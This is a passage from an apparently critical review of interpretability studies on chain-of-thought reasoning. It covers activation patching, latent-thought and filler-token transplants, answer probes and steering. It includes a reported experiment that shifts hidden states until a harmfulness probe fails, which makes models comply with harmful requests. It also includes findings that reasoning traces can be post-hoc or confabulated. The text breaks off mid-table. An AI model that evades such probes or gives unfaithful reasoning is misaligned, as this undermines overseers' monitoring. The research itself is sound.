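| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.045 | 0.955 | 2–6, 8–14, 25–29, 33–35 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 0.986 | 0–2 |
| phi-2 | 0.011 | 0.989 | 29–31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.011 | 0.989 | 29–31 |
| phi-1.5 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 21, 22 |
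| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.994 | 3–5, 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.999 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 1.000 | none |

The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column of the original table, including the number of layers, so one of them is probably a copying error.

Larger models did not score higher. Phi-4 is nearly four times the size of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but its mean index is less than a tenth as high. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's training on reasoning. That may be right, but the two models differ in other ways, and the Qwen models also score lower at 4 and 8 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion.

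A model can use the text and still have a low index at one layer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that it may already have copied what it needed to other positions in earlier layers. Later tokens can also read the reasoning from the unedited cache of those layers. Overwriting the reasoning positions in all layers at once would block both routes.

The test on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, used ten true and ten false answers. The index was zero for 17 of the 20 and never exceeded 0.01. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe this as a near-total bypass, but these prompts contained no reasoning for the model to bypass, only the phrase "Let's think step by step".

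Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested only one model on GSM8K, the older chat model DialoGPT-large, using 20 problems whose prompts contain full written solutions. The model's index averaged 0.37, with a maximum of 0.87 and five problems at zero. The same model averaged 0.014 on StrategyQA, so the score depends heavily on the task. The model could reach the high GSM8K values without following the argument, by copying the final number that a written solution usually contains.

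They also suggest that the model relies more on the reasoning when a problem is hard for it, but twenty problems are too few to establish this. The problem with the highest index has one of the least likely answers without reasoning (a log-probability of −16.9), but another problem has an even less likely answer (−19.2) and an index of zero.

In all three tasks, the prompts supply the reasoning text, so the results concern how a model uses reasoning it is given. A model might depend more on reasoning it generated itself, or it might depend less if its answer was already fixed before it generated the reasoning.

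### Attention heads patched in sequence

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) uses donor activations from a trace that the model itself wrote. The experimenters gave Qwen2.5-0.5B 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, with an example to follow that either showed the working or gave the answer directly. For every token in the trace, they copied the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, into the direct-answer run at the position just after "The answer is".

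Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues therefore grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, chose the three best heads for each group and patched all the chosen heads together. They selected heads separately for each of their two measures.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the patched run's probabilities for the next token with those of the step-by-step run. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if no token has a nonzero probability in both. The margin recovery ratio works like lift, but replaces accuracy with the gap between the correct token's score and the highest score of any other token.

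| Donor activations | Mean divergence | Mean margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0% |
| Trace for the same problem | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Trace for a different problem | 0.259 | 9.6% |

The row for a different problem provides the control that the single-state experiment on GSM8K lacked. Activations from another problem's trace produced 88% of the reduction in divergence and 54% of the recovered margin. Most of the shift in the output therefore doesn't require information about the problem, although support for the correct answer depends more on using the trace from the same problem.

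For the random-activation control, Dura and colleagues patched each head with a random vector, selected the heads that worked best and patched those together. This did not reproduce the gains. The control is useful because it includes a selection step, but the real patches had more chances to succeed, because each head had only one random vector but real activations from several word classes. They also selected heads and measured their effect on the same problems, so some of the gain in each row of the table comes from choosing patches that happened to work on those problems.

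Both measures cover only the first token of the answer, and a higher score on that token doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On one problem that the model got wrong under both prompts, the patch raised the probability of the scored token from 88.3% to 99.3%.

A sample of 32 can support claims about very large effects. When the experimenters set the heads chosen by divergence to zero throughout the step-by-step run, the number of correct answers fell from 21 to 0. Removing an equal number of random heads left 12 correct. If the two removals were equally harmful, a split of 12 to 0 on the same problems would be very unlikely (p = 0.0005). Removing the heads chosen with random activations left 4 correct, and a split of 4 to 0 is not significant (p = 0.125). The sample therefore shows that the chosen heads matter more than typical heads, but not that they matter more than heads that are merely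 sensitive to disturbance. It also provides little evidence about other models or harder problems.

### Insertion and overwriting together

Inserting activations from another run tests whether they are sufficient to change the output, while overwriting a run's own activations tests whether the run depends on them. Chen and colleagues did both with the same kind of features. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting features from the prompt with worked examples into the plain run made the correct answer more likely. They describe the effect of the reverse transfer as minimal in the main text, although one figure caption reports a gradual decline.

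If the effect was minimal, the features were enough to produce the gain, but the run with examples did not depend on them. That would be unsurprising, because the patch changed only the last position and later layers could still read the three examples in the prompt. For the same reason, an insertion can succeed even when the bypass score is high.

The heads that Dura and colleagues selected passed both the insertion and removal tests, but the two tests covered different parts of the computation. The insertion changed one position, just before the answer, and recovered less than a fifth of the margin. The removal continued through the whole trace and also damaged abilities the model needs even without reasoning, lowering accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34% to 9%. The model therefore depends on these heads for much more than the contribution measured by the insertion.

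## Swaps at continuous-thought and filler-token positions

Editing a model's internal vectors during ordinary written reasoning can work by changing the next word, as many of the GSM8K patches did when they led the model to start a written solution. Some models also compute at positions that contain no readable reasoning. At a continuous thought, the model passes a hidden state to the next position instead of choosing a word. At a filler token, the text is an irrelevant symbol, such as a dot, and it stays the same even when the experimenter changes the vectors at that position. If a swap at either kind of position changes the answer, the effect must have come through the model's internal vectors rather than through changed reasoning text.

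### Computing without words

A language model normally converts its last hidden state into a word and takes that word as its next input. With continuous thoughts, it skips the conversion. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, define the $k$-th thought as

$$z_k = h^{(L)}_{\ell_k - 1}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the position of the thought, and $h^{(L)}_{\ell_k - 1}$ is the last-layer hidden state at the position before it. The model takes $z_k$ as its input at $\ell_k$, runs all its layers, and uses the result as the next thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, it writes the answer.

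Models have to be trained to work this way, and the experiments below use two methods. COCONUT starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with thoughts, a few at a time, until no written steps are left. CODI trains one model as both a teacher, which writes out the steps, and a student, which produces only thoughts and an answer. Training pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's. Neither method checks what any single thought contains, so a thought may not correspond to a step.

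Some large models benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers in sequence or the alphabet between a question and its answer. With enough filler, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, because those positions can't attend to later tokens.

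### A state swap worked by hand

The model that Liang and Pan studied is a three-layer transformer with six continuous thoughts. They trained it with CODI on arithmetic modulo 50, which keeps only the remainder after division by 50. A two-step problem has three inputs and follows the rule

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The model has to work out the intermediate value $s_2$ to get the answer $s_3$. The table shows a pair like those in the swap test, with the same $x_3$ but different $s_2$.

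| | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3, 4, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Intermediate value | 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 | 5 × 6 + 1 = 31 |
| Last step | 13 × 7 + 1 = 92 | 31 × 7 + 1 = 218 |
| Answer | 42 | 18 |

After a swap, 18 counts as a flip to the donor's answer. Any answer other than 18 or 42 belongs to neither problem.

Averaged over all values of $x_3$, a random choice among the possible answers would match the donor's about 6% of the time. This is higher than the 2% expected from 50 equally likely remainders, because fewer answers are possible when $x_3$ shares a factor with 50. With $x_3 = 25$, for example, the answer is always 1 or 26. The 90.1% at the marker that opens the latent reasoning is far above the chance rate.

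The flip alone doesn't show which donor value the model used. Both problems end with 7, so the model would answer 18 whether the swapped state held the intermediate value 31 or the finished answer. Another of Liang and Pan's experiments makes a finished answer unlikely. They corrupted $x_3$ by doubling it, which in the example changes 7 to 14 and the answer from 42 to 33, and then patched in single thoughts from the uncorrupted run. A thought that held the finished answer 42 should have restored that answer, but patching thoughts recovered none of the lost accuracy. Patching the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The thoughts therefore seem to supply the intermediate value, while the last input reaches the answer position by a separate route.

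A donor with a different last input would test this more directly. With inputs 5, 6 and 9, the donor's intermediate value is still 31, but its answer is 30. A recipient that combined the donor's 31 with its own 7 would answer 18, which is wrong for both problems.

### Why the position of the swap matters

The flip-to-donor rate falls steeply from the earlier thoughts to the later ones. The next table compares it with a test in which Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to all but one of the thoughts and two markers, varying which one they left unblocked. They used only problems the model normally gets right, so accuracy without blocking is 100%.

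| Position | Flip-to-donor rate after a swap | Accuracy when the answer can attend only to this position |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | 0% | 4% |

The two columns differ most at the opening marker. Swapping the state there has the largest effect, yet the answer position gets almost no information from it directly, since blocking every one of these positions leaves 3.8% accuracy. The swap works because the model computes each thought from the one before. The first thought starts from the donor's state, and the donor's 31 can then spread to all six thoughts. The later thoughts could in principle recompute 13, since the recipient's own inputs, 3 and 4, are still in the prompt, but they rarely do.

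A swap at the fifth thought comes too late because thoughts 1 to 4 still hold the recipient's 13. Each is a good source by itself (the third alone gives 94% accuracy and the fourth 80%), so a single 31 competes with several copies of 13. This would also explain why a swap at the third thought affected only about half of the answers. Swapping thoughts 3 to 6 together would show whether the later copies matter when they all agree.

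The best position to patch also depends on the problem. On three-step problems, patches that repaired a corrupted first or second input worked mainly at the first two thoughts, while those that repaired the third worked best at the closing marker. The model seems to compute the second intermediate value at the end of the latent sequence, so a swap at an early thought would come before that value exists.

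On problems with four or more steps, the thoughts usually reveal only the last one or two intermediate values. Liang and Pan attribute this to arithmetic that discards information about earlier values. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 reduces 50 possible values to five, so much of the earlier information no longer affects the answer. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any non-zero number keeps all values distinct, so the answer still depends on every earlier step. On sequences of up to 32 inputs, accuracy with continuous thoughts was 44% for modulus 50 and 9% for the prime modulus 41. A model trained to write its steps scored 100% on both. The high flip rates were measured on two-step problems, so they don't show that thoughts carry a complete chain of reasoning on longer ones.

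### COCONUT thoughts swapped between exam questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion about COCONUT. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, a set of synthetic logic problems, and gave them five thoughts each. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and randomly swapped the thoughts between questions. For comparison, they did the same with written traces.

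| Model | Accuracy with own thoughts | With swapped thoughts | Answers changed | Accuracy with own written trace | With swapped trace | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% | 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.9% |

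The identical 75.2% for LLaMA 2 and Qwen may be a copying error, because LLaMA 2 is much the weaker model on this exam.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the base model reasons without them. The thoughts do have some effect, since swapping them changed 8% to 23% of answers. But in LLaMA 3, the changes that corrected an answer balanced those that made one wrong. If its thoughts held useful information about their own question, replacing them with another question's should have lowered accuracy. So for LLaMA 3 on this exam, that balance supports the conclusion better than a low rate of changed answers would alone.

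The comparison with written traces is less informative because a written solution to a multiple-choice question usually ends by naming an option. A model that copied the letter from another question's solution would be right about 25% of the time, close to the scores of LLaMA 2 and Falcon after the swap. Counting how often the answer matched the letter in the swapped-in solution would show whether the models followed the swapped reasoning or only its last line.

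Zhang and colleagues also made smaller, targeted edits. They trained a probe to detect harmful requests from a model's hidden states, then moved the states just far enough that the probe no longer classified the request as harmful. The edit counted as a success if the model then complied with the request. On LLaMA 3, 50% of edits to the written trace succeeded, compared with 5% of edits to the thoughts. On Qwen, the difference was small, at 11.9% against 9.6%. The gap was larger in a similar test that tried to give the model a different personality, where success rates were 47% to 100% for traces and 4% to 18% for thoughts.

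These edits test whether the thoughts carry the harmfulness of a request or the tone of a reply. A thought could hold an intermediate result without influencing either. The amount of editing also differs, because a written trace normally has many more tokens than the five thoughts used here.

In their last experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested for shortcuts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 with COCONUT on exam questions where the correct option was C three quarters of the time. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced data. In a second test, they added passages that hinted at the correct answer. The trained model scored close to 100% with such hints, 13% without them, and almost zero when the hints favoured a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that latent training encourages shortcuts, because errors caused by the hints jumped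 once the first continuous thoughts replaced written steps. But by then the model had also seen the biased data twice. Training another model on the same data with written steps throughout would separate the two causes.

### Removing, adjusting and transplanting whole sequences

Chang and colleagues disagree with the view that thoughts are placeholders, and call the early thoughts "causal hubs". They studied COCONUT and CODI in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on mathematical word problems. The next table shows how often each intervention changed the answer and how it changed the log-probability of the target answer.

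| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early thought towards an answer-supporting vector | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Take one gradient step on an early thought | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Transplant a written trace from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

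The removal results don't fit very well with the description of the thoughts as critical. Almost nine in ten answers stayed the same when all the thoughts were removed, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than 10.7 points. Keeping the first thought prevented only about a fifth of the changes, which is less than one would expect of a hub.

The targeted edits had larger effects, but Chang and colleagues chose their directions to have an effect. The gradient step moves a thought in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer. For a small step $\delta$, the change in log-probability is approximately

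$$\Delta \log p \approx g \cdot \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient. For a given length of $\delta$, this is largest when the step points along $g$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, a step of the same length in a random direction would typically have an effect 64 times smaller. So the experiment shows that the answer is sensitive to the thought. It doesn't show that the differences between one problem's thoughts and another's, which may lie in quite different directions, normally determine the answer.

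The transplant tests those natural differences, and it changed only 2.5% of answers, so the flip-to-donor rate is at most 2.5%. Chang and colleagues still describe the result as effective "plan transfer", because the transplanted thoughts scored higher than transplanted text on a measure of direction (48.3% against 30.0%). If that measure counts how often the answer's probability moved towards the donor's, an edit with no consistent direction would also score near 50%.

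Swapping in another problem's thoughts also did less damage than having no thoughts. This suggests that most of what the thoughts contributed was not specific to the problem. They may only provide the input format that came before answers in training, and thoughts from any problem would do that.

Later in the study, Chang and colleagues used such edits to improve accuracy. The gains were small, between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points across all models and tasks.

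### Why the results differ

The models differed in how much their answers depended on their thoughts. The size of the edit can't explain the disagreement, because Liang and Pan replaced a single state and changed nearly every answer, whereas replacing whole sequences of thoughts in much larger models changed few.

Liang and Pan's three-layer model had to solve a problem whose second step depends on the first. It almost always failed when the answer position could attend to the inputs but not to the thoughts and markers. The larger models have around ten times as many layers and can do much more computation at the question's positions. Many exam questions also ask for a fact already stored in the model, so five extra vectors add little.

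Training probably matters too. Liang and Pan's model learned from written intermediate values on the kind of problem they later tested. When they removed both the teacher's written steps and the pull towards the teacher's hidden state, intermediate values could no longer be read reliably from the thoughts. The models in Zhang and colleagues' swap test learned to use thoughts on logic puzzles but were tested on exam questions. Nothing in that training would have led a thought to hold, say, the relevant fact about contract law. That mismatch can't explain the weak transplant on word problems, though, because those models had trained on problems of the same kind.

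The choice of pairs affects what a swap can reveal. Liang and Pan's donor value fits the recipient's problem, since any number from 0 to 49 can replace 13. With two unrelated word problems, a number of eggs may be useless in a question about train times, so even a model that depends on its thoughts could have a low flip-to-donor rate. The rate of changed answers avoids this problem, because a model that needed its own value should go wrong without it. A fairer comparison would use pairs of word problems that differ in only one number, in a model that scores much worse without its thoughts.

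### Transplants behind a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues used matched pairs of this kind with filler tokens, in models far larger than those in the studies of continuous thoughts. They ran a donor and a recipient question with the same number of filler dots, and copied the donor's keys and values at the dots, in every layer, into the recipient's key-value cache. The recipient's visible text, including its question and worked examples, did not change. These experiments used a compressed copy of DeepSeek V3, which still benefited from filler after compression.

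In the simplest task, the two questions add the same number to different facts. For example, the donor question could be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the recipient question the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (14 + 93 = 107). An answer of 128 after the transplant would mean that the donor's filler had overridden the recipient's fact.

This happened in 13% of the 500 pairs with 100 dots. The rate was 22% among pairs where the model had answered the donor's question correctly and the recipient's wrongly. Brauer and colleagues also ranked all possible next tokens by probability. The donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th, although a rank gives little information about how probable the answer became.

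Retrieved facts might be a special case, so they repeated the test with values that the model has to calculate. One prompt states that bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, and asks for 2cad − 29. The model needs the intermediate value cad = 79 to get the answer 129. A matched donor could have bec = 40, which gives cad = 59 and an answer of 89.

On 409 such pairs, the rank of the donor's answer improved from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed 34.7% of answers, and 6.4% of all answers became the donor's (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 8.8%). As in the arithmetic swaps, donor and recipient share the last part of the calculation, so the filler could have supplied either the intermediate value or the finished answer.

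The filler carries usable values but doesn't seem to work like a written solution. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states, to see which numbers those states encode. Without filler, the values appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. The team presents this as a visual comparison on one task. It suggests that the transplants test a single pass of computation spread over many positions, rather than a series of steps in which each dot builds on the one before.

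### Which positions hold which value

In questions that add two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly in the early dots and the second in later ones. Brauer and colleagues used this pattern to test whether the positions where a number is readable are also the ones that affect the answer.

The two questions in each pair differ in only one of their two elements, and the model had answered both correctly. For example, tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6 = 80) could be paired with silver plus carbon (47 + 6 = 53). The filler encodes carbon in both runs, so a transplant should change only the model's representation of the first element. The transplant covered either the whole filler region, only the positions where the varied number was the top reading in more than 15% of examples, or all the remaining positions.

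| Varied number | Positions transplanted | Improvement in the donor answer's rank | Flip-to-donor rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

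For the first number, transplanting 12 positions produced 93% of the full shift in rank, while transplanting the other 41 produced 17%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the effects of separate transplants aren't additive. The number of positions transplanted therefore doesn't explain the difference. The remaining positions are a strong control because they come from the same donor run, and Brauer and colleagues chose both groups by what the logit lens could read, not by their effect on the answer.

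Each number seems to be spread over a group of dots, since stricter thresholds, which selected fewer dots, weakened the result. The groups partly overlap because some dots passed the threshold for both numbers, so the test doesn't show that each dot holds only one. The flip-to-donor rates are also low throughout, so the evidence that location matters comes mostly from the ranks.

### Corrupting an answer and transferring one

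In the equation task, 28.3% of answers changed to something other than the donor's answer. The same comparison gave a very different result for the arithmetic model.

| Swap | Answers changed | Changed to the donor's answer | Donor's share of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 91% |
| Arithmetic model, thought 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 82% |
| Arithmetic model, thought 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 79% |
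| DeepSeek V3, 100 dots, equations | 34.7% | 6.4% | 18% |

If the changed answers in the equation task had been spread evenly over 100 numbers, only about 0.35% of all runs would have given the donor's answer. The observed rate was 6.4%, so some transfer took place. But wrong answers tend to cluster around plausible values, so a transplant from a third, unrelated problem would give a better estimate of chance.

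Part of the gap exists because the answer changes if any other token ranks first, while a flip requires one particular token to do so. The donor's run may also have been wrong. If its filler held an incorrect value, the recipient could adopt that value and still not give the donor's correct answer.

The main reason is probably that the recipient can still work out its own answer. In DeepSeek V3, filler only reduces the answer position's attention to the question, from 15.8% to between 3% and 4% at the layer where that attention peaks without filler. Even with no filler, the model solves 31% of the equation problems in a single pass. After a transplant, the answer position may therefore receive 59 from the dots while it computes 79 from the question. The model could then output either answer, or a number that follows from neither problem. The arithmetic model almost always fails without its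 continuous thoughts, so a donor value that arrives early enough rarely has a second answer to conflict with.

If this explanation is right, transplants should succeed more often on problems that the model can solve only with filler. The higher flip rate among recipients that the model had answered wrongly is consistent with this, but the donors in those pairs were questions it had answered correctly, which could also have raised the rate. One could separate the two influences by first running each recipient question without filler, then comparing flip rates between the questions the model solves and those it fails.

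## A decision injected before the reasoning starts

Continuous thoughts and filler tokens contain no written argument for a swap to alter. In models that write a reasoning trace, researchers have injected a direction that represents a particular answer or action, either at the start of the trace or just before it. A change in the answer shows that the injection can affect it, but not that the model normally settles its answer before writing the trace. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls settling the answer first post-hoc reasoning and looks for it in hidden states.

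### An answer readable before the first step

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks. The models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement fits a short description, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a social action is acceptable. Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe reads the hidden state at the final colon.

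The probe is the difference between two averages. From 500 training questions per task, the experimenters averaged the states that preceded a yes and those that preceded a no:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its state and $w$. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen question it will answer "no", so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the range over the five models. Its last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per model and task, in which the experimenters replaced the trace with dots or with a version that implied the opposite answer.

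| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social actions | 0.99–1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe also predicts the model's mistakes. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning. A score based only on the correct answer would predict this model's answers with an AUC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but the probe reached 0.988. So the state at the colon contains information about how this particular model will answer.

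That is not yet a settled decision. On anachronisms, where the probe could read the answer almost perfectly, a wrong trace overturned it more often than on any other task. Cox and colleagues accept that the model holds its early answer "defeasibly". The dots had little effect, which shows that the models can often answer without a trace. But they may do so by working the answer out again from the question at the answer position, without using what the probe found at the colon.

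A probe may also be reading features of the question that happen to predict the answer. A classifier that sees only the text can test for this. Cox and colleagues did not include one, but *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, did. Before reasoning, the hidden states of its base reasoning model added little information about the decision beyond what the text provided. When the same model had to decide without reasoning, a probe at the same position reached an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier.

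In the run without reasoning, though, the decision is also the next thing the model writes. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these two signals on a synthetic task with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe recovered that candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. At the end of the prompt, probing recovered the final answer no better than chance, although the model went on to get 98.7% of the problems right. The pattern is not general, because for Qwen3-8B on exam questions the final answer was easier to recover than the candidate about to be named. This overlap between the decision and the next output is also less of a concern for the colon probe, because the next word there begins the reasoning.

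### Steering along the probe direction

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added $\alpha w$ to the hidden state at the probe's best layer for every token after the prompt, from the start of the reasoning through the final answer. They used questions the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer on each, with strengths from 2 to 20.

Steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. The control used a random vector drawn for each question, perpendicular to $w$ and equal to it in length. The probe direction outperformed the random vectors for every model and task.

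On a yes-or-no task, an edit that reduces a share $d$ of runs to guessing flips $d/2$ of the answers, so a 50% flip rate could mean only that the model has stopped reasoning. The random vectors levelled off at about this rate. The evidence is therefore the difference in flip rates between the two directions at equal strength, which was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where random vectors had the least effect. The rates exclude answers that the software couldn't parse, which became common at high strengths.

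The edits are also very large. As the formula is written, $\alpha = 1$ already adds the whole average difference between a yes state and a no state. If the average yes state is at +1 along the direction and the average no state is at −1, the weakest edit, $\alpha = 2$, moves a typical no state from −1 to 3, which overshoots the average yes state by the full difference between the two averages. The gap between the averages may widen later in the trace, but the experimenters measured it only at the colon. A flip under such an edit shows that the model responds to the direction, but it is weaker evidence that the ordinary variation along it, which the probe reads, determines the answer in unedited runs.

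In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering was hardly more effective than the random control. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models make more of their decisions in the trace. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe also separated traces in which an error carried through to the answer from those in which it didn't, but steering along the probe's direction didn't change error rates. An apparent rise from 5.3% to 30.3% in an early summary came from pooling groups of examples with very different fixed error rates.

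### Traces written under steering

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether traces that ended in a steered wrong answer contained a false statement, and whether the conclusion followed from the statements in the trace. The shares below come from a random sample of 200 judged traces.

| False statement? | Conclusion follows? | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Confabulation | 23.5% |
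| No | No | Non-entailment | 20% |
| Yes | No | Hallucination | 54% |
| No | Yes | Sound reasoning | 2.5% |

The judge gave the same label to 81.5% of these traces on a second pass. More than half of the traces were incoherent, and a minority argued coherently for the wrong answer. Hallucination increased with steering strength, so a sample restricted to weak steering would probably contain less of it.

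Confabulated traces are evidence against a general collapse in reasoning, because the false statement is the one required to reach the wrong answer. In one example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had to judge whether Ada finished first in a golf tournament. The prompt said that Mel finished above Ada. The steered model reversed this order, then correctly inferred from the mistake that Ada came first. But this doesn't show that the answer came before the mistake, because the trace would look the same if the vector had only made the model misread the sentence.

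Non-entailment is supposed to settle that point. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then labelled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. The text can't have produced this answer, but the vector was still active when the model wrote the answer and could have acted then. The experimenters randomised which option was A and which was B, so a preference for a letter can't explain the flips, though a push towards "no" as the model answers can. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and remain agnostic about whether steering edits an earlier commitment.

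Applying the vector only during the reasoning, and not during the answer, would remove the ambiguity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did this for Qwen3-4B on tasks that measure attitudes to risk. On several of them, steering only the reasoning shifted the model's choices about as much as steering every token, so the effect doesn't require steering the answer tokens, at least on those tasks. The answer tokens could still attend to the edited states of the reasoning through the key-value cache, so the result doesn't prove that the words of the reasoning alone caused the shift.

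### Tool calls before and after reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) stud
ies a different decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B: whether to call a tool or respond in words. Each model receives a request and a list of software tools. The problems come from When2Call, a benchmark for this choice, and a set built from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark.

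Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC fell at about 5% of the way through the trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the probe was wrong at the start or the decision changed during the reasoning.

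The main analysis has no text-only baseline. One is important here because the BFCL set combines a file of requests that no available tool fits with a file of simple requests that an available tool does fit. A probe that detected only whether a suitable tool exists would therefore predict the decision well.

The steering vector is again a difference between two averages, one over states that precede a tool call and one over states that don't. The experimenters added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout generation. The table gives the percentage of decisions reversed at the highest steering strength, with 100 decisions per row.

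| Model and benchmark | Direction of the push | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | towards a call | 62% | 29% |
| | away from a call | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | towards a call | 53% | 27% |
| | away from a call | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | towards a call | 21% | no such mode |
| | away from a call | 11% | no such mode |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | towards a call | 79% | no such mode |
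| | away from a call | 58% | no such mode |

In Qwen3-4B, steering worked better when the model reasoned first, usually by a factor of about two. This fits poorly with the view that the trace only explains a finished decision, since a vector that rewrote the decision directly should work about as well without a trace. Either the written reasoning amplifies the vector's effect, or the effect accumulates because reasoning gives the vector several hundred more tokens to act on. Applying the vector only before the first token would distinguish between these explanations.

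Without steering, the models generally reasoned longer about the decisions that steering flipped. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's unsteered traces averaged 420 tokens for decisions that steering towards a tool call reversed, and 158 for those it didn't. The difference is in the same direction in all eight rows, though it is negligible in one. Steering may mostly change decisions that were already close, and those are the least likely to have been made before the reasoning starts.

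Esakkiraja and colleagues used a more demanding control than a random vector, a true-or-false direction of similar size taken from a set of logic problems. It reversed no decisions, which is good evidence that the tool-call direction has relevant content. However, they describe applying the control vector only during generation, so it may not have been applied to the prompt, where the tool-call vector was also active.

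### Justifying a reversed tool call

One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning trace included the points that the tool adjusts volume and that this might be what the user wanted, and it ended with a call setting the volume to 100.

GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared every steered response with the unedited one and sorted it into one of six categories. The next table covers the reversed decisions that both judges put in the same category, combined across the steered models and benchmarks.

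| The steered trace | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call |
|---|---|---|
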